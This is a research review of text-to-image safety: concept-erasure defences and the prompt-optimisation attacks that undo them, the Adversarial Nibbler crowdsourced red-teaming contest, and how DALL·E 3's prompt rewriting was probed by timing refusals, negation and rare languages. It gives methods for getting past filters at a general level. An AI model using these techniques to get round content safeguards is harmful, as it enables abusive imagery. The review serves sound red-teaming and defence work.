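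On the I2P prompts, the number of flagged pictures fell from 796 to 134, compared with 417 for version 2.0, which had been expensively retrained. Raising the erasure strength, $\eta$, from 1 to 10 removed 92% of nudity instead of 83%, but the loss of accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%. Erasing whole objects was less reliable. Erasing French horns cut the share of horn pictures that a classifier recognised from 99.6% to 0.4%, but it also cut the classifier's accuracy on nine other kinds of object from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing churches sometimes removed the crosses but left the buildings.

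Gandikota and colleagues wrote that the method removes concepts permanently and "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The method leaves no filter to delete, but its training target contains only the concept's name, and the tests used ordinary prompts rather than ones designed to bring the concept back.

### Prompts that undo the protection

Anyone who downloads a protected model can also download the original, which makes a white-box attack possible. Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, give both models the same half-finished picture of a forbidden subject. The original model gets the original prompt $p$, and a program searches for a new prompt $p'$ that makes the protected model estimate the same noise:

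$$\min_{p'}\ \big\|\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z,p) - \epsilon_{\text{new}}(z,p')\big\|^2.$$

If the two models remove the same noise, they should end up with much the same picture.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, managed without the original model. They take a picture of the erased subject, add known noise $n$ to get $x_t$, and search for words that help the erased model identify that noise:

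$$\min_{p'}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|n - \epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t,p')\big\|^2.$$

Words can help in this way only if the model still associates them with such a picture. A search took about 26 minutes per prompt on one graphics card, compared with 35 for Prompting4Debugging, and added only three to five tokens to the front of each prompt. In tests on ESD models with 50 prompts per object, the attack raised the share of prompts that produced the erased object from 14% to 60% for churches, from 4% to 54% for parachutes, and from 2% to 24% for garbage trucks. On 142 I2P prompts for nudity, the attack succeeded 76% of the time against ESD and 82% against SLD-Max, including any prompts that worked without alteration.

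*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs only a text encoder such as CLIP, not the protected model or the original. The program takes pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "a cat on a sofa" and "a sofa", and subtracts the second embedding from the first. It averages the differences over many pairs to get a list of numbers that represents the concept. It then adds this list to the embedding of another prompt and searches for tokens whose embedding is close to the sum.

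Hsu and colleagues generated one picture for each of 95 I2P nudity prompts. A single Ring-A-Bell search raised the success rate from 13% to 36% against ESD and from 2% to 42% against SLD-Max. The rates were 56% and 58% when a prompt counted as a success if any of three versions of the search worked. Stable Diffusion's old safety checker was easy to remove, but putting it back behind the protected models cut the single-search rates to 9% and 7%.

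In *MMA-Diffusion*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2023) mainly attacked prompt filters. Their program uses a public text encoder's parameters to find a string with nearly the same embedding as a forbidden prompt but none of the words on a banned list. They then tried the strings on commercial image generators and, with ten queries, succeeded 83.33% of the time on Midjourney and 90% on Leonardo.Ai. A second attack, for picture editing, makes tiny changes to the user's uploaded picture so that the edited result gets past an image checker.

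In theory, a prompt that matches a forbidden prompt's embedding shouldn't defeat an erased model whose text encoder is unchanged, because the model has already learned to respond safely to that embedding. The attacks of Chin and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues avoid this limitation by searching for text that still makes the protected model produce the forbidden content.

### Half of the "safe" prompts

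Chin and colleagues also tested how reliably a good benchmark score shows that a model is safe. They started with 854 I2P prompts for nudity and, for each protected model, kept only those that gave an unsafe picture on unprotected Stable Diffusion and three safe pictures on the protected model. An ordinary benchmark would have counted each of these prompts as a success for the defence.

The researchers then altered the prompts with two versions of their search, and counted a prompt as broken if any of three pictures from either version was unsafe. They broke 67% of the 361 prompts that ESD had handled safely, 53% of the 204 for SLD-Max and 55% of the 112 for the next-strongest SLD setting. The fourth model used a negative prompt, which is text describing what the picture should not contain. They broke 41% of its 209 prompts. The pooled rate is about 56%, which fits the paper's summary of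 "around half". Each version of the search alone broke between 20% and 51% of the prompts.

The optimisation did not cause all of these failures. Inserting random tokens into the prompts, with no search, broke 14% to 23% of them, and shuffling the words broke 11% to 28%. Some of these prompts might have failed even without the changes, since three safe pictures don't rule out an unsafe fourth. Against the negative-prompt model, one version of the search broke 20%, barely more than the 18% for random tokens. This is worse for a developer relying on the benchmark than a clever attack would be, because it means that a small accidental change could make many "safe" prompts fail.

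ESD had the highest share of broken prompts, but this doesn't make it a weaker defence than SLD-Max, because it had handled more prompts safely to begin with. From the same pool, ESD handled 361 prompts safely before the attack and about 121 after it, compared with 204 and about 97 for SLD-Max.

The search could also give misleading results, because SLD and the negative prompt both interfere with the calculations that guide it. When Chin and colleagues switched the protection off while searching and back on for the test, one version of their attack succeeded on 41% of the prompts against SLD-Max instead of 26%. Part of SLD's apparent strength had come from making it harder to find attack prompts that still worked.

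Chin and colleagues warn that limited sets of supposedly safe prompts can create "a false sense of safety". I2P contains prompts that people wrote for ordinary Stable Diffusion, so a low score on it means that a protected model responds safely to those wordings. Chin and colleagues suspect that ESD may only have learned to separate certain words from unsafe pictures. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) later distinguished methods that destroy a model's ability to produce a concept from methods that guide the model away from it. Both kinds could pass the same fixed test. An attacker who has the model's parameters doesn't need to use words. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes attacks that learn a new embedding for the removed concept and use it to make the model draw the concept again.

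### Training against the attack

The natural reply was to use such attacks during erasure. *Six-CD* summarises most retraining methods as minimising

$$L = L_{\text{rm}} + \lambda L_{\text{reg}},$$

where the first term removes the unwanted concept and the second protects everything else. AdvUnlearn, the method in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), adds adversarial training to this. One part of the program looks for prompts that bring the concept back, and the other adjusts the parameters so that those prompts fail too.

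At first this caused a "significant utility loss": the model got worse at making ordinary pictures. The developers added a second term to the training objective, based on a selected set of harmless prompts whose results the model should preserve. They also retrained the text encoder instead of the part of the model that removes noise, which improved both resistance to attack and the balance between resistance and image quality. Other diffusion models could then use the same hardened encoder without retraining. These changes reduced the loss in image quality but did not remove the trade-off.

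Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoPrompt*, attacked AdvUnlearn with prompts that a person could read. Their attack is black-box and uses a language model to add a short ending to a harmless prompt. The program scores candidate endings by how closely the resulting picture resembles unsafe pictures and words, with penalties for unnatural text and banned words. It then trains the language model on the best endings, so that it can write new ones for prompts it hasn't seen before. (Several other black-box generators work on similar lines.)

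Liu and colleagues tested I2P prompts that had failed against AdvUnlearn when unmodified. They made three pictures per prompt and rejected any attack prompt that contained a word from a banned list. Their paper defines success backwards, but they appear to follow Chin and colleagues in counting a prompt as a success if at least one of its pictures is unsafe. The last column shows the average perplexity of each attack's prompts, which measures how unnatural the text is.

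| Attack | Nudity, AdvUnlearn | Violence, AdvUnlearn | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.5% | 0% | 11,646 |
| Attack of Zhang and colleagues | 3.0% | 35.1% | 2,776 |
| Prompting4Debugging, both versions | 9.5% | 60.8% | 4,599 |
| AutoPrompt | 30.5% | 66.0% | 167 |

AdvUnlearn held up better on nudity than the older defences, against which AutoPrompt scored 61.5% (ESD) and 70.5% (SLD-Max). On violence it did poorly against most of the attacks, perhaps because its developers had concentrated on nudity, objects and artistic styles. The comparison between attacks is somewhat unfair because only AutoPrompt was designed to avoid the banned words, so some of the older attacks failed because the word list blocked their prompts.

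Before running AutoPrompt's search, Liu and colleagues also added a short everyday phrase of their own to each prompt. Against the best of these defences, that phrase alone succeeded on 19.5% of the nudity prompts. Many minutes of optimisation achieved less, with Prompting4Debugging succeeding about half as often and AutoPrompt without the phrase succeeding on only 2%.

Old attack prompts would have made AdvUnlearn look safer than it was. When Liu and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn with prompts that had succeeded against three other protected models, only 10% to 11% worked.

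### Why gibberish is easy to catch

The earlier searches choose tokens for their effect on an embedding or a noise estimate, and nothing in those objectives rewards grammar. Most combinations of tokens are nonsense, so the winning combination usually is too. A language model can detect this by calculating how predictable each token $s_t$ is from the ones before it. Perplexity turns those probabilities into one number for a text of $T$ tokens:

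$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(s_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 167 means that the language model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 167 equally likely tokens. A service could, for example, reject every prompt with a perplexity above 1,000, which requires no information about the forbidden subject or the attack. This filter would catch a typical Ring-A-Bell prompt but let most AutoPrompt prompts through. A limit low enough to stop AutoPrompt would probably also block many ordinary users, whose prompts are often loose lists of names and styles.

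Average perplexities overstate how well the filter would work, even against gibberish. The perplexities of Zhang and colleagues' prompts have a mean of 2,776 and a standard deviation of about 11,700, so a few extreme prompts must be pulling the mean up. Their attack adds only a few tokens to the original prompt, and many of the results may look ordinary enough to pass.

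## 2023 and 2024: volunteers collect harmless-looking prompts that produce harmful images

A perplexity filter is little help against implicitly adversarial prompts, which read as harmless. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Parrish, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023) proposed a public contest in which volunteers would collect such prompts and the organisers would publish the results as test data.

Companies mostly did their red teaming in private. In a second paper called *Adversarial Nibbler*, which reports on the first round, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) object that this leaves the public unable to compare failures or influence what counts as harm. Companies with too few testers also supplement them with automatic methods, which miss subtle harms. OpenAI had acknowledged that its early testing of DALL·E 2 covered too few prompts that produce images more harmful than what they ask for.

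The proposal divided implicitly adversarial prompts into "subversive" and "benign" ones. On a service that forbids pictures of cats, a subversive user might ask for a small lynx kitten on a sofa, while a benign user might ask for a farmhouse kitchen with a saucer of milk and get a cat without meaning to. A company can learn from both what an abuser could do and what its ordinary customers will run into.

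### How a submission worked

The contest ran on Dynabench, a platform for collecting test examples against working models. A participant typed a prompt, and the site returned up to 12 pictures made by DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. It shuffled the pictures and didn't name the models, so participants' opinions of a model wouldn't affect their choices. Participants could reword the prompt and try again as often as they liked, and the site saved every attempt.

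A participant who saw a harmful picture selected it and answered four questions:

- Which attack, if any, did the prompt use?
- How would the prompt read if it openly described the picture?
- What kind of harm does the picture show?
- Which group of people, if any, does it target?

For the kitchen prompt, the answer to the second question might be "a cat drinking milk in a farmhouse kitchen".

Five raters then judged each submission, from a pool of 14 professionals trained in safety policy. On Dynabench, participants usually check each other's work, but the organisers thought it unethical to make people look at harmful pictures as a condition of taking part. If $k_i$ is the number of raters who judged the prompt in submission $i$ safe and its picture unsafe, the participant's score was

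$$V = \sum_i \frac{k_i}{5}.$$

A submission that divided the raters still earned partial credit. But because points were added up, participants could also score well by submitting many weaker entries. For example, 100 submissions that each convinced two raters would earn 40 points, the same as 40 submissions that convinced every rater.

To encourage variety, the organisers multiplied the score by a creativity factor. Participants in the top tenth for the range of their attacks, harms or targeted groups earned 0.05 for each. Participants could also earn 0.1 for prompts that were unusually far apart in meaning, 0.1 for rewritten prompts, and 0.5 for keeping near-copies below 5%, which was more than all the other bonuses combined. Only 25 participants had submitted the five different prompts needed to qualify for these last three bonuses.

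### What the first round collected

Between 1 July and 10 October 2023, 214 people tried about 12,000 different prompts, and 88 of them submitted 1,518 prompt-image pairs. About one in ten of the prompts led to a submission. Participants chose what to submit and no human rater checked the rest, so this share isn't an attack success rate.

The table compares the attacks that participants said they had used with those that at least three of the five raters recognised. Participants and raters could choose more than one attack.

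| Attack | Participant's answer | At least three raters |
|---|---|---|
| No concrete attack | 754 (50.1%) | 342 |
| Sensitive terms, such as a religion or nationality | 360 (23.9%) | 265 |
| Something that looks like the forbidden subject | 210 (14.0%) | 87 |
| Harmless ideas that are unsafe in combination | 164 (10.9%) | 1 |
| Coded language or symbols | 147 (9.8%) | 336 |
| Other | 88 (5.9%) | 355 |

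In half of the submissions, the participant named no concrete attack. Quaye and colleagues consider this consistent with their aim of finding prompts that produce harmful images for no obvious reason. However, the raters saw coded language more than twice as often as the participants did. Some participants may have written suggestive prompts without thinking of them as attacks, so we can't infer from the 50% how many prompts were innocent.

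Participants could also describe their methods in their own words. In these notes, the organisers found two families of strategy missing from their form. One, which they called word play, includes describing a thing by its appearance, leaving a phrase vague, and saying what the picture should not contain. Image models often ignore negation, so "a sofa with no cat on it" may well produce a cat. If cats were forbidden, a keyword list would block this reasonable request, but a classifier that accounted for the negation would allow it, and the user would still get a picture of a cat.

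The other family of prompts exploits gaps in the models' and filters' coverage of religion, culture and history. Some prompts led to pictures that break a religious rule. Others used a phrase that is harmless in most places but has a second meaning in one culture. Participants also found that the models drew African and Asian landmarks less well than European and North American ones, a failure that no filter could fix.

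Quaye and colleagues also looked for words that went with particular harms. They used normalised pointwise mutual information, which for a word $w$ and a harm $h$ is

$$\text{NPMI}(w,h) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{P(w,h)}{P(w)\,P(h)}}{-\ln P(w,h)}.$$

The score is 0 if the word and the harm occur together only as often as chance would predict, and 1 if neither occurs without the other. Some of the highest-scoring words were openly suggestive, but many were everyday words for colours, food and places, which would make a poor blocklist. Some were associated with several kinds of harm.

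The contest encouraged participants to publish their methods, and Sharma (2023) did so in *Discovering Safety Issues in Text-to-Image Models*. Brack, Schramowski and Kersting (2023), in *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks*, started from existing prompts by real users in I2P. They removed the 34% that contained any of about 800 words banned on Midjourney. Of the rest, they kept those with at least a 50% chance of producing an inappropriate picture, which left about 1,100. Users could easily get around the banned list by accident, since it often included one form of a word but not another.

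One volunteer tried 7,161 prompts, about 59% of the total, and submitted 566 pairs, or 37%. The median participant tried seven prompts. The organisers can't have kept to the proposal's planned limit of 50 requests a day, which would have allowed only 5,100 over the 102 days of the round. For their analysis, they drew a random 147 of this volunteer's submissions and repeated the draw ten times. But the percentages in the table above imply a total of about 1,505 submissions, so the table's counts seem to include nearly all of this volunteer's submissions.

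### Where raters and classifiers disagreed

Quaye and colleagues ran the submissions through five text classifiers and seven image classifiers, all proprietary. They counted a prompt or picture as unsafe if any relevant classifier gave it a high probability of harm. They took the human verdict to be safe if at least three of the five raters chose "safe", and unsafe otherwise, so "unsure" votes had the same effect as "unsafe" votes. All figures below are percentages of all submissions.

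| Human verdict | Classifiers: safe | Classifiers: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt safe | 43.9% | 8.6% |
| Prompt unsafe | 32.8% | 14.8% |
| Picture safe | 25.7% | 3.7% |
| Picture unsafe | 9.9% | 60.6% |

The text classifiers passed 69% of the prompts that the raters considered unsafe, or 32.8% of all submitted prompts. The image classifiers missed 14% of the unsafe pictures, or 9.9% of all submitted pictures.

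Even the 14% figure understates the problem, because more than half of the submissions were sexual, and the image classifiers detected those very well. They caught 99.5% of the pictures that at least two raters had labelled sexual and then judged unsafe, but only 59% of the violent ones.

The raters judged the submitted picture unsafe for 86.7% of the 504 prompts that the text classifiers missed. Participants submitted a prompt only after finding a picture they considered harmful, so this figure doesn't measure how often such a prompt produces an unsafe picture. Across all submissions, the raters agreed with the participants about 70% of the time.

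Quaye and colleagues explain the text classifiers' poor performance by saying that people notice hints in the context that classifiers miss. That is plausible, but the raters also judged the picture first and could still see it when they judged the prompt. A prompt will look more suspicious to someone who has just seen the harmful picture it produced. The text classifiers had only the words, as a real prompt filter does, so part of the 69% may come from the order of the questions.

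The same figures show that most raters judged about 470 submissions (31%) to be what the contest had asked for, a safe prompt with an unsafe picture. Another 40% had an unsafe picture but a prompt that the raters wouldn't call safe. Anyone who wants to test a system only on harmless-looking prompts should therefore select them by the raters' votes, which the organisers published for each submission.

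Among public classifiers, Perspective API, a tool for detecting abusive comments, flagged 0.3% of the submitted prompts, while a classifier trained on Reddit posts flagged 54%. Stable Diffusion's safety checker caught 40% of the pictures that the raters judged unsafe. Quaye and colleagues recommend using several classifiers, having people check at least a sample of the pictures, and repeating the assessment as classifiers improve.

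### The missing stereotypes

The raters mostly agreed with participants about sex and violence, but rarely about stereotypes and bias. Participants labelled 821 submissions as sexual, and at least three raters applied that label to 769. The corresponding numbers were 322 and 214 for violence, and 407 and 3 for stereotypes and bias.

Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds and experiences affect what they recognise as a stereotype. The design of the contest probably contributed too, because the participant saw up to 12 pictures but the raters saw only the one that the participant had selected. If a model draws a cat every time somebody asks for "a pet", the bias is obvious from a dozen pictures, but a rater who sees only one can't detect it. Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that the data cover only harms that are visible in a single picture.

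Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, tested whether raters' backgrounds affect what they judge harmful. They took 1,000 prompt-image pairs from the contest, favouring those that had divided the trained raters, and showed them to 637 people from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. By majority vote, the trained raters had called 24% of these pairs unsafe. The trained raters and two automatic classifiers missed many cases of bias that the larger group considered harmful, and all three passed 307 of the 450 pairs in the bias category. As groups, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 bias pairs that everybody else would have passed.

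The two sets of ratings aren't quite comparable. The new raters answered twice on a five-point scale, once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others, and the researchers used the higher answer, which makes a harmful verdict more likely. The researchers also didn't know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't separate the effect of background from that of policy training. But agreement among the new raters was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so an attack success rate for stereotypes will depend heavily on who the raters are.

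### Why the organisers did not rank the models

The contest collected failures of five image models, but Quaye and colleagues decided not to publish a comparison of which model failed most. They wanted to find new kinds of harm rather than grade products, and they didn't want to advertise weaknesses to abusers. The public services they used could also change their models, filters and prompt rewriting at any time during the contest, so a prompt that failed in July and one that succeeded in September might have been run on different systems with the same name.

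A ranking would have had other problems. Participants could pick whichever harmful picture they liked, and they adjusted their wording according to what the whole group of models had just produced. A model could also receive more submissions because its pictures were more realistic or because the site displayed more of them. The public *Adversarial Nibbler Dataset* still allows the models to be compared to some extent, because it has a column naming the model behind each attempted picture, but the comparison would be subject to the same problems.

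### Later rounds in Africa and India

About 57% of visitors to the first round's prompt page were from North America, 13% were from Europe, and none were from Africa. The organisers had advertised mainly to academics and held events at American universities.

The second round of the Adversarial Nibbler challenge ran from 16 October 2023 to 31 January 2024 and focused on Sub-Saharan Africa. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes talks at developer conferences in Ghana and Nigeria, online sessions, an event in Lagos and themed challenges. Of the 111 participants, 83 came from 14 countries in the region, and the round added about 3,000 examples. Only 127 of 3,716 prompts used African languages, but many more mentioned local peoples and places.

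A prompt in Nigerian Pidgin produced a picture of a cat's eye, which no general list of forbidden subjects would include. Some participants objected to the picture because they associated cats with witchcraft and thought it might frighten children.

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger project that used the same interface in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. Staff at four universities supervised the students and checked their submissions. At least 524 students submitted 26,139 pairs. Only 83 of about 20,500 different prompts also appeared in the earlier contest data. This small overlap somewhat overstates how new the prompts are, since both collections have many prompts on common themes such as violence and professions, and much of the earlier material that differed greatly from the new prompts came from a single participant.

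Local recruitment changed the subjects of the prompts. The earlier prompts focused heavily on art, while the students wrote more about food, rituals, places and social customs. The share of prompts with a culturally specific term was lower, at 58% compared with 74% in the earlier data. The students also reported failures that the contest's categories didn't cover. In Punjab, students flagged black cats crossing a road as a bad omen. In Karnataka, a student expected a child greeting an elder respectfully to touch the elder's feet, but the model drew a handshake. It's unclear what a company should do with such reports, since a filter against black cats would make no sense in most of the world. Rastogi and colleagues leave the question open.

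Many students mixed English with a local language. To see whether this confused prompt filters, the researchers translated the mixed prompts fully into English and compared the verdicts. Of the prompts that a classifier called ShieldGemma flagged in English, 39% passed in their mixed form. For Perspective API the figure was 25%. Other prompts passed in English but were flagged when mixed. With Perspective API, 5.3% of all the prompts were flagged only in English and 5.0% only in their mixed form, so the total share flagged hardly changed. Mixing languages made the filters less consistent but not much more lenient overall. An attacker can still benefit by trying several versions and keeping one that passes.

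### The cost of continuing

The organisers wanted to keep collecting prompts because each group of participants found things that earlier groups had not, and because models and filters keep changing. Published prompts also become less useful as tests over time. The *Adversarial Nibbler Dataset* partly addresses this by withholding a test set that researchers must apply to see. But withheld prompts become outdated too, and Quaye and colleagues say that the contest data are not enough on their own for a safety benchmark.

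Nobody can repeat a round exactly, because the results depend on who took part and on the models and filters in use that month. If fewer prompts succeed in one round than in the last, the models could be safer or the participants less inventive. Volunteers also repeat themselves. During the project in Africa and India, the researchers sent supervisors monthly lists of overused prompts, and some of the most common terms resembled examples the researchers had used in training workshops.

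The work is also slow. Raters took just over five minutes per submission on average, so rating each of the 1,518 pairs five times would have taken more than 600 hours, or about 45 hours per rater. The contest had collected 3,748 different prompts by the end of the fourth round. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues later used language models to turn 1,000 of them into 27,650 new prompts in about 12 hours (*From Seed to Harvest*, 2025).

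People spent much of that time looking at disturbing pictures. The raters' screen blurred each picture until they chose to see it, and they had access to professional support. The volunteers got advice to take breaks and talk to others, and links to outside help. In the later project, students could drop out at any time without penalty. In Punjab, the budget also covered a mental health counsellor, and about 39% of the students there used the service.

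## 2023 to 2025: a language model rewrites the prompt before the image is made

In October 2023, a week before the first Adversarial Nibbler round closed, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* described how ChatGPT users got pictures from the company's new image generator. They told GPT-4, the language model behind the chatbot, what picture they wanted, and GPT-4 sent DALL·E 3 a more detailed prompt in place of the user's own words. In an example from Villa and colleagues, a request for a fluffy cat became a paragraph about a bushy-tailed grey and white cat, a sunny window ledge, house plants and a blue curtain swaying in the breeze.

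The added detail improved the pictures, and the rewriting also worked as a safety filter. GPT-4 could refuse to write a prompt or leave out whatever broke the rules, for instance by replacing a politician's name with "a political leader". Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* explains that the company, which sold access to DALL·E 3 through its Azure cloud service, rewrote every request by default, partly to steer the model away from sexual, hateful and violent pictures.

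OpenAI had altered prompts before. *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that Thao Phan and Fabian Offert found evidence in 2022 that DALL·E 2 added words such as "woman" to prompts to make the people in its pictures more diverse. GPT-4 had similar instructions and sometimes overapplied them. For example, it put a Filipino man and a white woman among the potato citizens in a scene about tiny potato kings.

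OpenAI tested the whole system on 500 prompts from early users that were likely to produce pictures of public figures. GPT-4 refused 33.8% of them, and the image generation stage refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a public figure, and the rest produced pictures without one. (0.7% of 500 is 3.5, so that figure may count pictures instead of prompts.) We can't tell how often rewriting the prompt prevented a picture of a public figure, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of the other pictures came from prompts that GPT-4 had altered.

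OpenAI also gave DALL·E 3 a new image classifier for sexual content and trained it against the weakness that Rando and colleagues had called prompt dilution. The developers pasted sexual images over a fifth of the area of harmless pictures so that the classifier would learn to react to a small part of a picture. They also pasted harmless patches into other pictures so that it wouldn't just learn to detect pasting. This training raised the detection rate from 48.4% to 64.1% on 64 difficult pictures, many with only a small offending area. Checking three parts of each picture instead of only the centre raised it to 78.1%.

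### Why odd strings stopped working

SneakyPrompt and similar attacks choose tokens for their effect on the image model's text encoder, but those tokens may never reach the encoder if a language model rewrites the prompt first. Suppose an attacker has found a made-up word that makes the image model draw a cat. If GPT-4 recognises that the word means "cat", it can apply the rule against cats. Otherwise, it will probably drop the word, interpret it differently or refuse. The search also gets less useful feedback, because GPT-4 may rewrite the same tokens differently each time, and a new result may not come from the search's latest change.

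*Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (Deng and Chen, 2023) describes this as two separate checks, one that the prompt is safe and one that it makes sense. Replacing a forbidden word with gibberish may pass the first check but fails the second. The paper's experiments don't include the older attacks, so they don't test this explanation. SneakyPrompt's later score of 0% on DALL·E 3 is consistent with it but doesn't show which safeguard stopped the attack.

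Prompts in ordinary words were harder to block. OpenAI's testers got early versions of DALL·E 3 to produce forbidden pictures by using what the company calls visual synonyms, which are harmless words for something that looks like the forbidden thing. For example, if a service banned pictures of milk, a user could ask for a glass of white paint. OpenAI concluded that filtering prompts wasn't enough by itself.

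### Timing the refusals

OpenAI published a list of DALL·E 3's safeguards but not the order in which they ran. Villa and colleagues worked out much of the order from response times, because a blocklist can reject a prompt almost at once, while an image filter can act only after the image has been generated.

They began with DALL·E 2, using 25 words and names that it always refused and a misspelled version of each. They alternated between the two spellings, so that changes in server load would affect both equally, and took the median response time for each. DALL·E 2 refused every correctly spelled word within 0.25 seconds. It also refused every misspelled word, but took longer. Apparently, the misspellings got past a blocklist and a slower filter caught them. Villa and colleagues suggest that the slower filter compared embeddings, but the timings can't confirm this.

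A test of DALL·E 3 used 3,402 prompts, made by putting 42 prompts from earlier attacks into 27 languages and three forms. Most refusals arrived within five seconds. A smaller group arrived after about 12.5 seconds, slightly later than the typical successful picture, which suggests a filter on the finished image. The fastest refusal took 1.07 seconds, compared with less than 0.14 for DALL·E 2, so either the language model ran before any filter or the first filter was much slower than the old blocklist. DALL·E 3 also sometimes refused a prompt on one try and accepted it on another, as would be expected if a filter checked the rewritten text, which varies between tries.

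Villa and colleagues could time the rewriting and the drawing separately because ChatGPT sent the rewritten prompt to the user's browser while GPT-4 was still writing it, although the page never displayed it. In 362 runs with harmless captions, the rewriting almost always took less than 4.8 seconds and the drawing almost always took more. They then collected 40 error messages. The timing of the messages about content policy suggested an early filter on the text. The messages that mentioned only an unspecified issue all arrived late enough for a picture to exist. Villa and colleagues think an image filter had rejected the picture, which is plausible, but a fault during drawing could have produced the same timing. OpenAI acknowledged the leak in October 2024.

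There is good evidence that DALL·E 3 had both early and late filters, and that the language model acted before at least one of them, but the evidence on what each filter did is weaker. For example, OpenAI lists its Moderation API, a public tool that scores text for harm, among the classifiers that screened ChatGPT conversations. Villa and colleagues found 19 prompts that this tool flagged but DALL·E 3 accepted, and concluded that the tool played no part in DALL·E 3's refusals. Both accounts may be correct, because Villa and colleagues ran this test through OpenAI's programming interface rather than ChatGPT. DALL·E 3 refused 95% of the prompts that the tool flagged and only 43% of the others, so OpenAI may have used a similar classifier with a higher threshold.

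Response times are useful to attackers as well as researchers. SneakyPrompt's search can't identify which filter blocked a prompt. A program that also measured the delay could identify which blocked prompts got furthest through the system, and base new attempts on them.

### How much the rewriting softened prompts

Villa and colleagues used the Moderation API to measure how far GPT-4 toned prompts down. The tool gives a text 11 scores between 0 and 1, one for each kind of harm. If $m_O$ is the list of scores for the original prompt and $m_R$ the list for the rewritten one, the change in toxicity is

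$$\frac{\lVert m_R\rVert-\lVert m_O\rVert}{\lVert m_O\rVert}\times 100\%,$$

where $\lVert m\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. Suppose a prompt scores 0.6 and 0.8 on two kinds of harm and zero on the rest, so that $\lVert m_O\rVert$ is 1. If the rewritten version scores 0.10 and 0.12, $\lVert m_R\rVert$ is about 0.16 and the change is −84%.

That is close to the median change of −83.72% for the 33 English prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted, apparently out of 126 (42 prompts in three forms). The mean change was closer to zero, at −64.46%, because GPT-4 softened some prompts much less than others.

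These figures measure the wording of the prompts, not the content of the pictures. If GPT-4 replaced "cat" with "a small whiskered animal that purrs", a cat classifier might give the text a much lower score, but the picture would still show a cat. In one of the paper's examples, about a starving and injured child, rewriting lowered the toxicity by 97.81%, yet the new text still described malnutrition and visible fractures. Some of the measured softening may therefore be euphemism, which could help a prompt get past any text filter applied after the rewriting.

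### The same 84 prompts on two systems

Villa and colleagues also sent 84 adversarial prompts to both DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. The prompts came from earlier attacks and were translated into languages with little training data.

| | DALL·E 3 accepted | DALL·E 3 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 accepted | 47 | 11 |
| DALL·E 2 rejected | 8 | 18 |

DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 gave different results on 19 prompts (23%). The overall acceptance rates alone would hide much of this change, because DALL·E 2 accepted 58 prompts (69%) and DALL·E 3 accepted 55 (65%).

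Of the 58 prompts that got past DALL·E 2, 11 no longer worked on DALL·E 3. But DALL·E 3 also accepted 8 prompts that DALL·E 2 had rejected, which was 31% of everything DALL·E 2 rejected. A tester who had saved only the prompts that worked on DALL·E 2 would have missed those 8. Replacing a filter can therefore allow prompts that the old filter blocked, as well as block prompts that it allowed, and a fixed set of past successes can reveal only the newly blocked prompts.

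Some of the 19 disagreements may be due to chance, since DALL·E 3 didn't always treat the same prompt the same way. A second test is less open to this objection. The researchers sent DALL·E 2 100 of the most harmful-looking prompts that GPT-4 had written and DALL·E 3 had accepted. DALL·E 2 refused 23 of them, so OpenAI can't simply have applied DALL·E 2's filter to the rewritten prompts. Neither test counted how many accepted prompts produced forbidden images.

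### Negation and rare languages

Villa and colleagues found two weaknesses that came with the language model. One involves negation, which image models often ignore, as participants in Adversarial Nibbler had already noticed. GPT-4 understands "not", so even if its instructions tell it never to name cats, it may send the image model a request for an animal that is not a cat. The image model may then ignore the "not" and draw a cat. This gets around the rewriting because GPT-4 is better at language than the image model.

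The researchers suspect that the fault comes from training on captions, which describe what a picture contains and rarely what is missing from it. In a public CLIP model, two prompts that differed only in the word "not" had embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.956. DALL·E 3 may have used a different encoder, though. The paper gives examples of the attack but no success rate.

The other weakness is languages that are rare on the internet. Most of a language model's safety training is in English and carries over poorly to languages that make up a tiny share of the training text. DALL·E 3 accepted prompts in several of these languages, though not all, much more often than prompts in English. Acceptance alone could mean that GPT-4 had misunderstood the request and asked for something harmless, so the researchers also ran an image classifier on the pictures. For the two languages they single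 out, it found more than 2.3 times and 1.4 times as many harmful pictures as for English.

The paper gives these multiples without the underlying percentages. The scale on its chart of harmful pictures stops at 20 per language, out of 126 requests, so a few errors by the classifier could change the multiples considerably.

### Six countermeasures

Villa and colleagues propose six changes that a company could make fairly cheaply:

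- Delay each refusal so that it takes as long as a randomly chosen successful request. Adding random delays wouldn't be enough, because an attacker could repeat a request many times and look at the shortest response.
- Hide the rewritten prompt from the user, and delete it from the language model's conversation history once the image model has used it. The language model then can't reveal it later.
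- Translate prompts from rare languages into a widely used one before checking them.
- Remember rejected prompts for a limited time and refuse exact repeats immediately.
- Send the user's browser only the information that it needs.
- Use the same filters on old and new image models, so that attackers can't learn anything by comparing the two.

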